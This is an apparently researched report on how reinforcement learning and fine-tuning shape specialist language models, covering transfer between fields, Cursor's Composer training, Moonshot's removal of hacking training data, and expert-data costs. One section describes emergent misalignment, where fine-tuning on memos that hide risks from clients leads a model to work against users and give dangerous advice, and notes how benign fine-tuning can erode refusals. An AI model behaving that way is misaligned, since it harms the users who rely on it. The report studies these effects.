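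*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

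With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved on a school mathematics test. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

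Distillation did extend the range of problems a model could solve. A 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given, presumably because those solutions contained approaches the smaller model would not have found.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, large gains may still be possible. With each of the six reinforcement-learning algorithms they compared, the trained model's score on a single attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's score when allowed 256 attempts at each problem. Closing that gap would require no new abilities, and it would be a much larger improvement than any Harvey reported for Tenet.

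The best-known reply is *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu and colleagues trained for longer. According to Khatri and colleagues, *ProRL* trained a 1.5B-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 chip-hours, and found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

Later tests support both sides. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a 14B Qwen model's single-attempt score rose by 2.1 points, but its best-of-64 score fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also found that best-of-1,024 scores usually fell in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the best-of-1,024 score from 34% to 51%. Adding some programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one coding test. Training seems most likely to widen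 the range of problems a model can solve in areas where the base model starts out very weak.

But a wider range doesn't prove that the abilities are new. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training raises that to once in 100. With 1,024 attempts, the base model succeeds about 10% of the time and the trained model almost always, so the ability looks new. With 100,000 attempts, both would almost always succeed. Whether training created the ability or only made it more reliable hardly matters to a legal department, because its staff wouldn't read 10,000 draft memos to find a good one.

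The same paper also compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to that question. Some of those approaches would probably appear in a larger sample of the base model's answers.

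### Long tasks

Most of this evidence comes from single questions, while a specialist like Tenet may take hundreds of steps to finish one assignment. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, 2026) trained models on interactive tasks such as writing code and querying databases. The trained models beat the base models at every number of attempts tested. But their advantage shrank when the number of steps was limited, and on some tasks the base models did better.

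This seems to be because training mainly taught the models to recover from mistakes. When the team put a 4B model and its trained version in the same situation partway through a coding task, the trained version chose the better next action only 46.8% of the time. After the team inserted a mistake, it did so 67.3% of the time. It completed the task in 38.5% of those cases, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

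Correcting more mistakes can make a large difference over a long task. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 10% of its steps, and any mistake it fails to correct ruins the work. If it corrects 40% of its mistakes, it completes a 20-step task 29% of the time. If it corrects 70%, it completes the task 54% of the time, even though it makes mistakes just as often. On a five-step task, the same improvement raises the completion rate only from 73% to 86%. A model also can't correct a mistake if it has no steps left.

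*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The team tested 14 pairs of models, each a pretrained model and the finished version its developer released, on three sets of tasks with tools. They gave the pretrained models a simple harness to help them call the tools. By the team's measure, extra attempts helped the pretrained model more than the finished one in 36 of 42 comparisons.

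The difference was especially large for Gemma 4 31B on a simulated shopping site. The finished model succeeded in all 128 attempts on 26% of the tasks, while the pretrained model did so on none. But the finished model also failed every attempt on 44% of the tasks, compared with 12.4% for the pretrained model. In the Gemma family, larger pretrained models needed fewer attempts to overtake their finished versions. On the shopping tasks, the pretrained 31B model needed only about three, while the pretrained 4B model hadn't caught up after 128. If this applies more widely, specialists built on large base models may lose more from training that narrows their range.

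The two studies compared different things. Zhu and colleagues trained models for the tasks in question, whereas Oh and colleagues mostly measured the effect of developers' general post-training. Oh and colleagues also switched off the finished models' extended reasoning, which may have understated what those models can do. But they also found a narrower range after training on a single task, so the disagreement isn't settled.

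Part of an apparent ceiling may also come from forgetting during training. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) reports that versions of a model saved at different points in one run can together solve far more problems than the best single version. Each update can add one ability and damage another. Using earlier versions to teach the latest one how to solve problems it had forgotten improved performance again after ordinary reinforcement learning had levelled off. Developers can therefore get more out of an apparently stalled run without a new base model.

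### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, has published one of the most detailed accounts of scaling up a commercial specialist model. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a programming model released in March 2026. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token.

Cursor first continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code. The model's loss on Cursor's own code fell log-linearly, so each doubling of the training lowered it by about the same amount. Cursor describes no levelling off at this stage.

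A lower loss is useful only if it leads to a better programming agent. Cursor tested this by giving three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same short fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copies with lower loss reached higher rewards, so the extra pretraining seems to have improved the results of reinforcement learning. But three versions of one model are limited evidence, and Cursor compared rewards after a fixed number of steps, so the better versions may have learned faster without being able to reach a higher reward in the end.

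For Composer 2 itself, Cursor then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, inside the same harness its customers use. It never trained on the same task twice and used more of the harder tasks as the run went on. It also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because of the problem with near-ties.

Average scores and best-of-k scores both rose throughout this training. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's Sasha Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. It may have been, but training can also widen the range of problems a model can solve by making rare solutions more common, as the BoxNet result may illustrate. The rise in both scores is better evidence that Composer 2 avoided the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. Cursor's large and varied supply of tasks may have helped, since a model that never sees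 a task twice is less likely to settle on a few familiar solutions.

In May 2026 the company released Composer 2.5, which has the same base model. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model began to solve most of its training problems during reinforcement learning, so it had little left to learn from them. Cursor therefore selected and created harder problems throughout the run, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind of synthetic task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and Composer 2.5 has to rebuild it.

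The table shows what each round added. The scores for Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 come from Cursor's own tests, and the last column comes from Digital Applied (2026).

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Gain over base | Further gain from Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 25.3 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 8.6 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 14.4 | 7 |

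The second round of training added less than the first on all three tests, although the comparison is rough because Composer 2.5 was scored on a slightly later version of CursorBench. The gains were largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work. Kimi K2.5's developer reports a SWE-bench Multilingual score of 73.0 in its own setup, which would reduce Composer 2's gain on that test to 0.7 points.

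Still, 6 to 11 points in about two months is a substantial improvement with the same base model. It brought Composer 2.5 close to the best general models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it scored 63 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5, each in its own developer's harness at a high reasoning setting. Composer 2.5's faster and more expensive version cost $0.44 per task, while Opus 4.7 cost $4.14.

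The extra training was probably expensive. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter, puts Cursor's own training at 85% of the total compute behind Composer 2.5. If that is right, Cursor used more than five times the compute that went into the base model. It is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. The move to a larger model fits Khatri and colleagues' finding that larger models have a higher performance ceiling, but it also means the next round of gains will cost far more than adapting a free model did.

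### How much can a model learn from a score?

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect shrinking returns. It compares how much information a model receives per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning (RL). In pretraining, every token shows the model whether its prediction was right. Ord estimates that this supplies about 3 bits per token for most of training, since the model can already guess much of the text.

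A pass-or-fail score gives the model at most 1 bit of information for a whole rollout. Over a rollout of 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Over a million tokens, it is 3 million times less. The model gets the full bit only when it has an even chance of succeeding. At a 5% chance of success, the average falls to 0.29 bits, because failure is the expected result. As specialists take on longer assignments, each score therefore takes more compute to produce and may give the model no more information than before.

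Ord points out that these figures are upper limits and that some information is worth more than the rest. Knowing whether a memo was acceptable is useful to a legal assistant, while the exact wording of a hasty web forum comment is not. Graders can also supply more than 1 bit. If a rubric has 50 equally weighted criteria, the number met can take 51 values, which could carry up to 5.7 bits. Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits per rollout, and even 5.7 bits would still leave a millionfold gap at more than a hundred thousandfold.

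Feedback inside the rollout could help more. Cursor added such a method for Composer 2.5, whose rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a short hint listing the available tools. The hint makes the model give the wrong tool a lower probability, and the program then trains the model to do the same without the hint. This form of self-distillation gives the model feedback on a particular mistake that would barely affect the final score.

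Training a specialist may also take very little information. The scores used to train Tenet contained far less information than a model gets from training on a few hundred contracts. But Tenet's base model had already learned the law and how to write, so the training only had to teach it to use that knowledge on long assignments.

In a separate paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates the returns from OpenAI's published charts for its early reasoning models. On a mathematics test, using 100 times as much compute to answer each question raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. He concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in answering compute takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He expects such increases to become impractical soon, because they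 were feasible only while reinforcement learning was a small part of total training compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, for example, used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, so a 27-fold increase would have made the two equal.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that using extra compute when answering is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve. But it warns against relying on the 10,000-fold figure, which is based on a few points from charts whose compute axes have no numbers. Better methods can also make the curve steeper. Epoch AI notes that Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO on comparable tests, and expects that developers have made further progress since the models Ord studied. Even a steeper curve has to flatten somewhere below 100%, though, so better methods may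 help models reach the same ceiling sooner without raising it.

Ord thinks reinforcement learning has succeeded so far because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. His example is DeepMind's Atari programs, which became far better than people at individual video games, although training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If he is right, the lack of information is a more serious problem for a developer trying to improve a general model than for Harvey or Cursor, whose models need to be good at only one kind of work.

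## Does training in one field improve a model in others?

Ord's Atari example suggests that skills a model learns through reinforcement learning carry over little to tasks unlike the ones it trained on. Researchers call this carrying over "transfer", and the amount that occurs in language models greatly affects the cost of improving them across many fields. Suppose a developer wants to improve a model in 50 professional fields, and $10 million of training raises the score in one field by 10 points. Without transfer, raising all 50 scores by 10 points costs $500 million. If training in each field also adds 2 points in every other field, and these gains add up, training in five fields gives the other 45 their 10 points for $50 million. Strong transfer would also make it harder for specialised systems to stay ahead of general models, which would improve at specialised work without being trained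 for it.

A model could carry knowledge, reasoning or working habits from one field to another. A model that trains on supplier contracts learns what an indemnity is, which helps with insurance policies but not with chemistry. Learning to follow a chain of conditions to its conclusion helps with both insurance and chemistry, as do habits such as making a plan, searching the files before answering and checking a total. Most tests measure a mixture of the three. Tenet's gains on other companies' legal tests seem to come more from better habits than from new knowledge.

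### The same task with different rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested models on tasks that differed slightly from those they were trained on. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In a second task, the model navigated city streets. It learned to give compass directions such as "northeast", then had to give commands such as "slightly left" in the test.

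The team briefly fine-tuned an 11B Llama model so that it answered in the right format, then compared further fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The table shows success rates under the new rules, measured per step for navigation.

| Task | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
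| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

In all four cases, reinforcement learning helped and fine-tuning hurt. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably happened because the fine-tuned model kept giving compass directions that the new rules didn't allow. Navigating worse wouldn't explain such a complete fall.

The gains in the card game are small, though, and the model still failed at least 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning also let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program, and Chu and colleagues found that more rounds of checking improved performance under new rules. So some of the benefit may come from learning to correct mistakes. Because the tasks stayed the same, the study doesn't show whether learning to navigate would help with anything else.

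### From mathematics to everything else

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight models that developers had trained to reason. They found that most of the models that did well at mathematics had not improved much in other fields. The training method predicted transfer between fields better than model size did, and gains carried over more with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning. Because the models also differed in their data and base models, the team also ran a controlled experiment.

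They trained copies of a 14B Qwen base model on the same set of mathematics problems. For fine-tuning, a larger Qwen model wrote out its reasoning and the team kept the solutions that reached the right answer. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and the reward depended only on the final answer. The table gives the average score on four tests of each kind. (The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

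| Kind of test | Base model | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tests that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

On this evidence, mathematics training helps almost everywhere if it uses reinforcement learning. However, two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning comes from one planning test, on which the base model scored 10.7, the fine-tuned model 68.6 and the reinforcement-learning model 65.4. Since both kinds of training raised the score so much, the base model may often have failed to answer in the form the test required. Without the planning test, reinforcement learning raised the average from 36.6 to 46.2, while fine-tuning raised it only to 37.5.

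The planning test affects the team's own measure of transfer even more. Their Transferability Index is

TI = (average relative gain in other fields / average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

A relative gain divides the improvement by the starting score, so a test with a very low starting score can outweigh the rest. The published index for reinforcement learning on other reasoning is 79.6, but it falls to about 15 without the planning test. Mathematics training still helped with science and coding, but far less than it helped with mathematics.

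The losses from fine-tuning also need careful interpretation. On one factual test, the fine-tuned model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3, which again looks more like a problem with the form of its answers than a loss of knowledge. Joshi and colleagues' work on forgetting suggests that gentler training settings might have avoided some of this damage.

Huan and colleagues also looked at which words each kind of training made more likely. Reinforcement learning mostly affected words that connect steps of an argument, such as "But" and "So", while fine-tuning affected many kinds of words, including some irrelevant to the problem. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning on mathematics mainly teaches a model the habit of stopping to question a step before going on, which could help in other fields even if the model learned no new facts about them.

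### Which fields help which?

Results from newer studies are more mixed. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, alone and in pairs. Training on puzzles raised accuracy on the puzzle test to around 30%, but training on any other field raised it little or not at all. Logic also benefited little from training in other fields. The paper suggests this is because pretraining includes few logic problems and puzzles, so the model has less existing ability for other training to bring out.

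The order of training also mattered. A model that trained on science and then on mathematics scored 12.9 points lower in science than one that trained on science alone. Thomson's specialist training came with a smaller loss, of 4 points in coding. Developers may therefore have to train on several fields together or, if they train on one after another, repeat some of them.

Visual tasks show similarly mixed results. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one of six categories of task at a time and tested them on all six. Training on broad categories improved performance in other categories, while training on narrow ones such as geometry helped less and sometimes did harm. The worst cases occurred when models learned strategies that work in one task but are wrong in another. For example, training on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely, lowered performance on the number puzzle 2048 by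 2.7 points. Transfer between games that take many turns was weaker still, which is discouraging for specialists like Tenet that work through long assignments.

The paper scores each training field by its "transfer breadth", the sum of all the improvements it produces:

B(s) = Σₜ max(0, Δₛ→ₜ)

Here Δₛ→ₜ is the change on field t after training on field s. The formula counts every loss as zero, so a field still has a breadth of 5 if training on it adds 5 points in one field and removes 10 in another. A developer would therefore want to see the losses separately.

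*ROSS* (2026) found more encouraging results with a 35B Qwen model already trained with reinforcement learning. The method trains the model again on selected parts of its own earlier attempts. Training on mathematics attempts improved every coding and instruction-following score measured. Training on code attempts changed three mathematics scores by −1.77, +1.61 and +2.70 points, which could easily be noise.

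In the mathematics run, plain fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts did better than the ROSS method on all three tests outside mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises, but it fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that what matters is how close the training answers are to those the model already gives.

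*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for an explanation in the data, and tries to close the gap by filtering the fine-tuning examples. It cites work in which small models trained on a stronger model's solutions reasoned better than models trained with reinforcement learning. A company that can't afford reinforcement learning may therefore get some of the same transfer by choosing its fine-tuning examples well.

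The OECD judges that gains from training models to reason appear less general than gains from pretraining, and expects the fastest progress where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics. This judgement is based on a reading of the evidence up to October 2025 rather than an experiment. One reason to expect narrower gains is that pretraining pushes a model to improve in many subjects at once, while training on a set of mathematics problems does not.

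### Why do test scores rise together?

Models that do well in one field usually do well in others, even though transfer is this uneven. Epoch AI compared how the same models rank on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between tests in different categories.

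Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. This method looks for weighted combinations of scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. One combination accounts for about half of the variation. Its listed weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it works like a measure of general ability.

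Scores in different fields can rise together even when training in one doesn't help with the others. Suppose a developer releases a new model each year and trains it separately in law and chemistry. The law scores are 40, 55 and 70, and the chemistry scores are 45, 60 and 75. The models rank in the same order on both tests, even if none of the legal training helped with chemistry. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation, as opposed to a "deep" one in which a single underlying ability drives performance across fields, and notes that benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

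The way researchers collect the data can also strengthen the correlation. One of the benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. In the component analysis, Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made the scores look more alike than they are. Most of these models also come from developers who wanted them to be good at everything. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its general index even if very capable in its own field.

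After general ability is removed, the next combination gives high scores to models that are good at operating computers and weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. The top five models on it are all versions of Claude, and the bottom five are all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. That slightly favours the contingent explanation, but the combination is only borderline significant, and the models it ranks highest and lowest date from 2025 or earlier.

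Developers are buying training environments for one industry after another, which would be wasteful if training in a few fields could improve a model in all the rest. This also suggests that transfer between fields is limited, but it isn't conclusive either, because developers might buy the environments even with good transfer if direct training worked better still.

### What happened when Moonshot left out hacking

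To separate the two explanations, someone has to change the training in one field and measure the effect. Moonshot AI came close to this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3, the base of Tenet, with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of fields at once.

The model's hacking ability rose steadily during this training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and in the reinforcement learning tasks. Maier says nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, although training it on security tasks comes fairly close to that. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages before releasing the model's parameters but kept the general coding tasks,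 as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) also reports.

Moonshot then compared versions with and without the material by testing them on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by the attacker. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

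| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the security material (released) | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% |

When Moonshot removed the security material, 48 points of the 57-point improvement over Kimi K3 remained. There are several possible explanations. One is that training in other fields produced more than 80% of the new hacking ability, which would be remarkable transfer.

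Kimi K3's original pretraining, which Moonshot did not repeat, presumably included a good deal of material on software security. The new training may have taught the model to use this knowledge over a long task by testing an idea, reading the error and trying again. Zhu and colleagues' work on recovering from mistakes suggests how much difference that can make. In this case, the model mostly carried over this way of working, which would have helped much less in a field that pretraining had barely covered.

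Some security training may also have survived the filter. Ordinary programming data contains many bug reports and corrections, and learning to fix a memory error is hard to separate from learning to exploit one. Even if the filter was perfect, attacking software requires much the same skills as debugging it. The result is therefore good evidence of transfer between closely related kinds of programming, but weak evidence that training on programming helps a model with contracts.

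Kimi K3 may also have started out unusually weak at hacking. In a joint test by British and American government institutes, it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may be the reason. If Kimi K3 learned to program partly by imitating other models' ordinary coding answers, its hacking could have lagged behind its general programming ability. Further training of almost any kind might then have closed some of the gap.

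The 9.5-point drop from removing the security material is easier to interpret, because the two versions differed mainly in that material. The released model fails on 19% of tasks instead of 9.5%, so direct training in the field halved the failures even after training in hundreds of other fields. This may be the more useful half of the result for a company deciding whether to specialise. To learn how much general coding contributed, Moonshot would have to train another version that leaves out both the security material and general coding.

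### When bad behaviour carries over

Transfer can also be unwelcome. If someone fine-tunes the contract assistant on memos that deliberately hide risks from the client, it will write bad memos, but it might also start giving dangerous medical advice, even though none of the memos were about medicine. This effect, in which a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly across many subjects, is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues drew attention to it in 2025.

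This is possible partly because any change that makes the bad memos more probable lowers the fine-tuning loss. The model could learn something specific, such as leaving out liability caps, or something general, such as working against the user. Both lower the loss, and nothing in the training examples penalises the general version.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found signs of such a general change inside the models. Narrow fine-tuning shifted the models' internal activity on unrelated test questions, and this shift overlapped moderately to strongly with the shift on the training prompts. The damage was broad, but some questions were affected much more than others. The models' internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly they would answer it afterwards, so a company could in principle use it to decide which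 questions to test most carefully.

Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong example of a model that learned the data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues showed that gentle training can preserve old abilities, but here the bad behaviour seems to be part of what the model learns from the examples. Keeping such examples out of the training set is more reliable, though it takes some care when another model writes them.

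Training on harmless examples can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which is another case of forgetting. In a set of ten thousand ordinary contract questions, the model probably does what the user asked in every example and never refuses.

The remedies for forgetting should help here, since they protect whatever behaviour the developer includes. The legal department could write a few hundred dangerous requests, collect the original model's refusals and mix both into the training data. It should also run the same requests before and after training, because a contract test won't reveal whether the model has stopped refusing, and some base models rarely refuse to begin with. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with hacking in the government test without resistance, so a company that builds on it would have to add refusals.

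## What do human experts supply, and what does it cost?

If training in one field does little to improve a model in most others, a developer that wants its model to be good at law, accounting and nursing needs training material for all three. Text about accounting is easy to find, but a record of how a good accountant works through a messy set of books usually doesn't exist until somebody pays an accountant to make one.

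### What experts make

The simplest thing experts supply is a label, such as a lawyer's note that a clause breaks company policy. A worked example takes longer because the lawyer writes out the whole answer. Developers use both for supervised fine-tuning. They can check quality by giving some items to two lawyers separately and asking a third to settle any disagreements.

For a preference judgement, the lawyer reads two memos and picks the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to give each memo a score r, so that

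P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If memo A scores 2 and memo B scores 1, the formula predicts that lawyers will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the lawyers' choices, and the reward model can then grade new memos. Choosing between memos is quicker than writing one, but a choice doesn't record the lawyer's reasons. Lawyers who preferred Harvey's 2024 model to GPT-4 usually did so because its answers were longer and more complete, and a reward model trained on those choices might score answers on length alone.

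A rubric does record the reasons. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how AI developers obtain rubrics. Specialists sign contracts, typically for at least three months, to design tasks, write the expected solutions, specify what to reward and sometimes grade the model's work. People still write most rubrics, although a few companies are trying to have models do it.

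An environment needs software engineers to build the simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a financial-data terminal, and people from the profession to write the tasks. Barber and Denain gathered answers for Epoch AI from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. Their interviewees cared most about whether a high score means the model really did the task. One founder said that checking a grader for loopholes takes many rounds.

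The task must also be possible. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If it never does, a second expert can try the task without seeing the solution.

Some training material is a by-product of ordinary work. When a programmer fixes a bug in an open-source project, the project's history records a description of the problem, the change to the code and often a test. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a collection that started from 450,000 such changes. An automatic filter kept a change only if at least one test failed before it and passed afterwards, and if the change broke nothing that had worked before. This filter and some other requirements left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original number.

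Few professions keep public records that include a way to check whether the work is correct, but some keep records of judgements. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on what eight disciplines had published and how prestigious the journals were. They wanted the models to judge which untested ideas deserve attention, a question with no set of correct answers to check against. Journals' decisions also reflect fashion and reputation, so models trained on them may learn those as well.

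### What the work pays

Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers in October 2026, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Specialists in condensed-matter physics could get $170 and software engineers up to $120. On Prolific, a British platform for data work, experts now make up 30% of participants.

Most of the work pays less. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, lists the median hourly rate advertised on each of these platforms in the four weeks to 4 December 2026.

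| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 |
| Law | $141 | $20 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 |

The gaps arise partly because platforms recruit in different countries. But they remain large among jobs open to US residents, where Surge AI's median for law, medicine and finance was $300 and Volga Partners' was $24. The job titles probably cover very different work, from writing a rubric for a merger to checking whether a chatbot's answer is polite.

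The developer pays more than the expert receives. Mercor, one of the largest firms that recruit experts and sell their work to AI developers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, and 91% of it came from makers of foundation models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the same documents, adds that about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. At that ratio, a developer pays about $600 for an hour of work by a lawyer who receives $400.

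Mercor's network has more than five million experts, according to its chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. If they had equally shared two-thirds of the $614 million, or about $410 million, each would have earned about $80 in six months, so a small minority must be doing most of the paid work.

The business is still growing quickly. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion at the end of October 2026. Mercor raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion. Kourabi and Patel put the revenue of Surge, a rival, at close to $1 billion a year in January. A third firm, Snorkel AI, raised $350 million in September at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B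 valuation*).

### The cost of an environment

Kourabi and Patel report that a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000, though rare ones reach $20,000. Two founders said that customers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use.

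One copied program can support hundreds of tasks, and a developer can use it again for later models. If the copy costs E, each of its N tasks costs T, and the developer uses them all in m training runs, the cost per task in each run is

(E/N + T) / m

Suppose a developer buys a copy of a contract-management program with 200 tasks at $1,000 each.

| Training runs | With a $20,000 copy | With a $300,000 copy |
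|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,100 | $2,500 |
| 5 | $220 | $500 |
| 10 | $110 | $250 |

These figures assume that the tasks stay useful. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, because the model has little left to learn from it. If models improve so quickly that the developer needs 200 new tasks for each run, reuse spreads the cost of the software but not the cost of the experts' work. Keeping the $300,000 copy for ten runs then lowers the cost per task only from $2,500 to $1,150, and the experts' tasks make up 87% of the total.

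$1,000 also buys less than two hours from a $400 lawyer hired through Mercor. Writing a rubric with 50 criteria, like those Harvey used for Tenet, could easily take longer. Harvey says expert data was crucial to Tenet and that Mercor and others helped produce it and correct synthetic material, but it doesn't publish the cost. At $200 to $2,000 each, its roughly 1,750 environments would have cost between $350,000 and $3.5 million.

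Besides paying experts, developers have to manage them, which Barber and Denain's interviewees said was harder than finding them. One worried about contractors handing in work written by a language model, because the developer would then be paying a lawyer's rate for text it could have generated itself. A founder said the company's revenue was limited by how many tasks of the required quality it could produce.

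### How Bridgewater taught a model its investors' judgement

The investment firm Bridgewater, working with Thinking Machines, has given one of the clearest accounts of how expert labels can improve a model. Its analysts receive more articles, reports and emails than they can read. Bridgewater wanted a model to pick out what mattered, and in June 2026 it published results on six tasks:

- deciding whether a news article is relevant to a senior investment professional
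- deciding whether a central bank document signals which way interest rates will move
- deciding whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question
- deciding whether a research document is all recurring boilerplate or also has new analysis, and finding where that analysis ends
- finding where boilerplate begins in a document
- finding where boilerplate begins in an email

An answer counted as correct if it matched the one Bridgewater's investors gave. Bridgewater first tested five frontier models with a prompt that only stated the task, then tested them with instructions its experts had written. The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks.

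| Model (2026 release date) | Plain prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February) | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February) | 50.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (5 March) | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (23 April) | 48.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May) | 45.6% | 78.0% |

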